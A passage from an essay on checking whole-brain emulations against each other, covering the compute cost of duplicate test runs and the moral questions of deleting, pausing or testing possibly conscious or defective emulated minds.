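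Running the emulations is probably a small part of the budget. Schons estimates that the simplest model of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors. At $2 an hour each, running 650 one-hour tests on each of two emulations would cost $52 million. Current simulations perform far worse. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors at 1/120 of real speed, with too few synapses per neuron. At that speed, the same tests would cost over $4 billion.

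Moral harm may be a larger concern, and there is no agreed way to include it in the formula. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethical questions and consciousness out of their report. If an emulation of a person is conscious, those 1,300 test runs would contain 54 days of experience that nobody would remember unless the project saved each run.

How bad this is depends partly on what happens when a run ends. If the project restores an emulation to its saved state after an hour, one could compare the loss to the effect of a drug that blocks new memories. But each run diverges from the others, and someone who thinks a separate stream of experience is a separate person could call deleting it a death. The drug comparison is more plausible for an hour than for a simulated year, about the length needed to test slow learning.

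Even if an exactly repeated computation adds no new experience, as some people would argue, that would rarely apply to cross-checking. Only a bit-for-bit rerun is an exact repeat, and it provides little evidence about whether the emulation is faithful. The useful comparisons are between emulations from different builders, which diverge almost at once and may have different memories from the start.

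Comparing two emulations also makes it likely that somebody will run a defective mind. A project builds the second emulation because it suspects that one of them may be wrong, and a faulty emulation might be confused, frightened or in pain. If the fault affected speech, it might also be unable to report this. Deliberately damaging copies to see whether both emulations respond alike creates more defective minds.

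A person could agree before death to be copied and tested, and each copy would remember agreeing. But a copy could still change its mind when it learned that it was the one to be switched off, and it would have as much reason as the other copy to think of itself as the original person. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, in which case no one person could consent as the one being emulated.

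But refusing to run duplicates has a moral downside too. A single unchecked emulation might suffer from an undetected fault for decades, which is far worse than a few weeks of testing that would have revealed it.

A project can create fewer minds by making most comparisons before anything runs. Reconstructions, synaptic strengths and isolated neurons can all be compared without a working brain, and 20-millisecond tests are probably too short for any experience. Animal emulations can expose many software faults first, though they raise a milder form of the same problem. The project would then need whole-brain runs only for questions that nothing else could answer.

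The project would also have to decide in advance what to do with the emulation that lost the comparison. If it paused the emulation instead of deleting it, it could still be possible to repair and restart it, as long as somebody kept paying for the storage. Schons puts the memory needed for a human emulation at one to three petabytes, which would cost about $6 million to store at the price Payne's figures imply for the mouse images.
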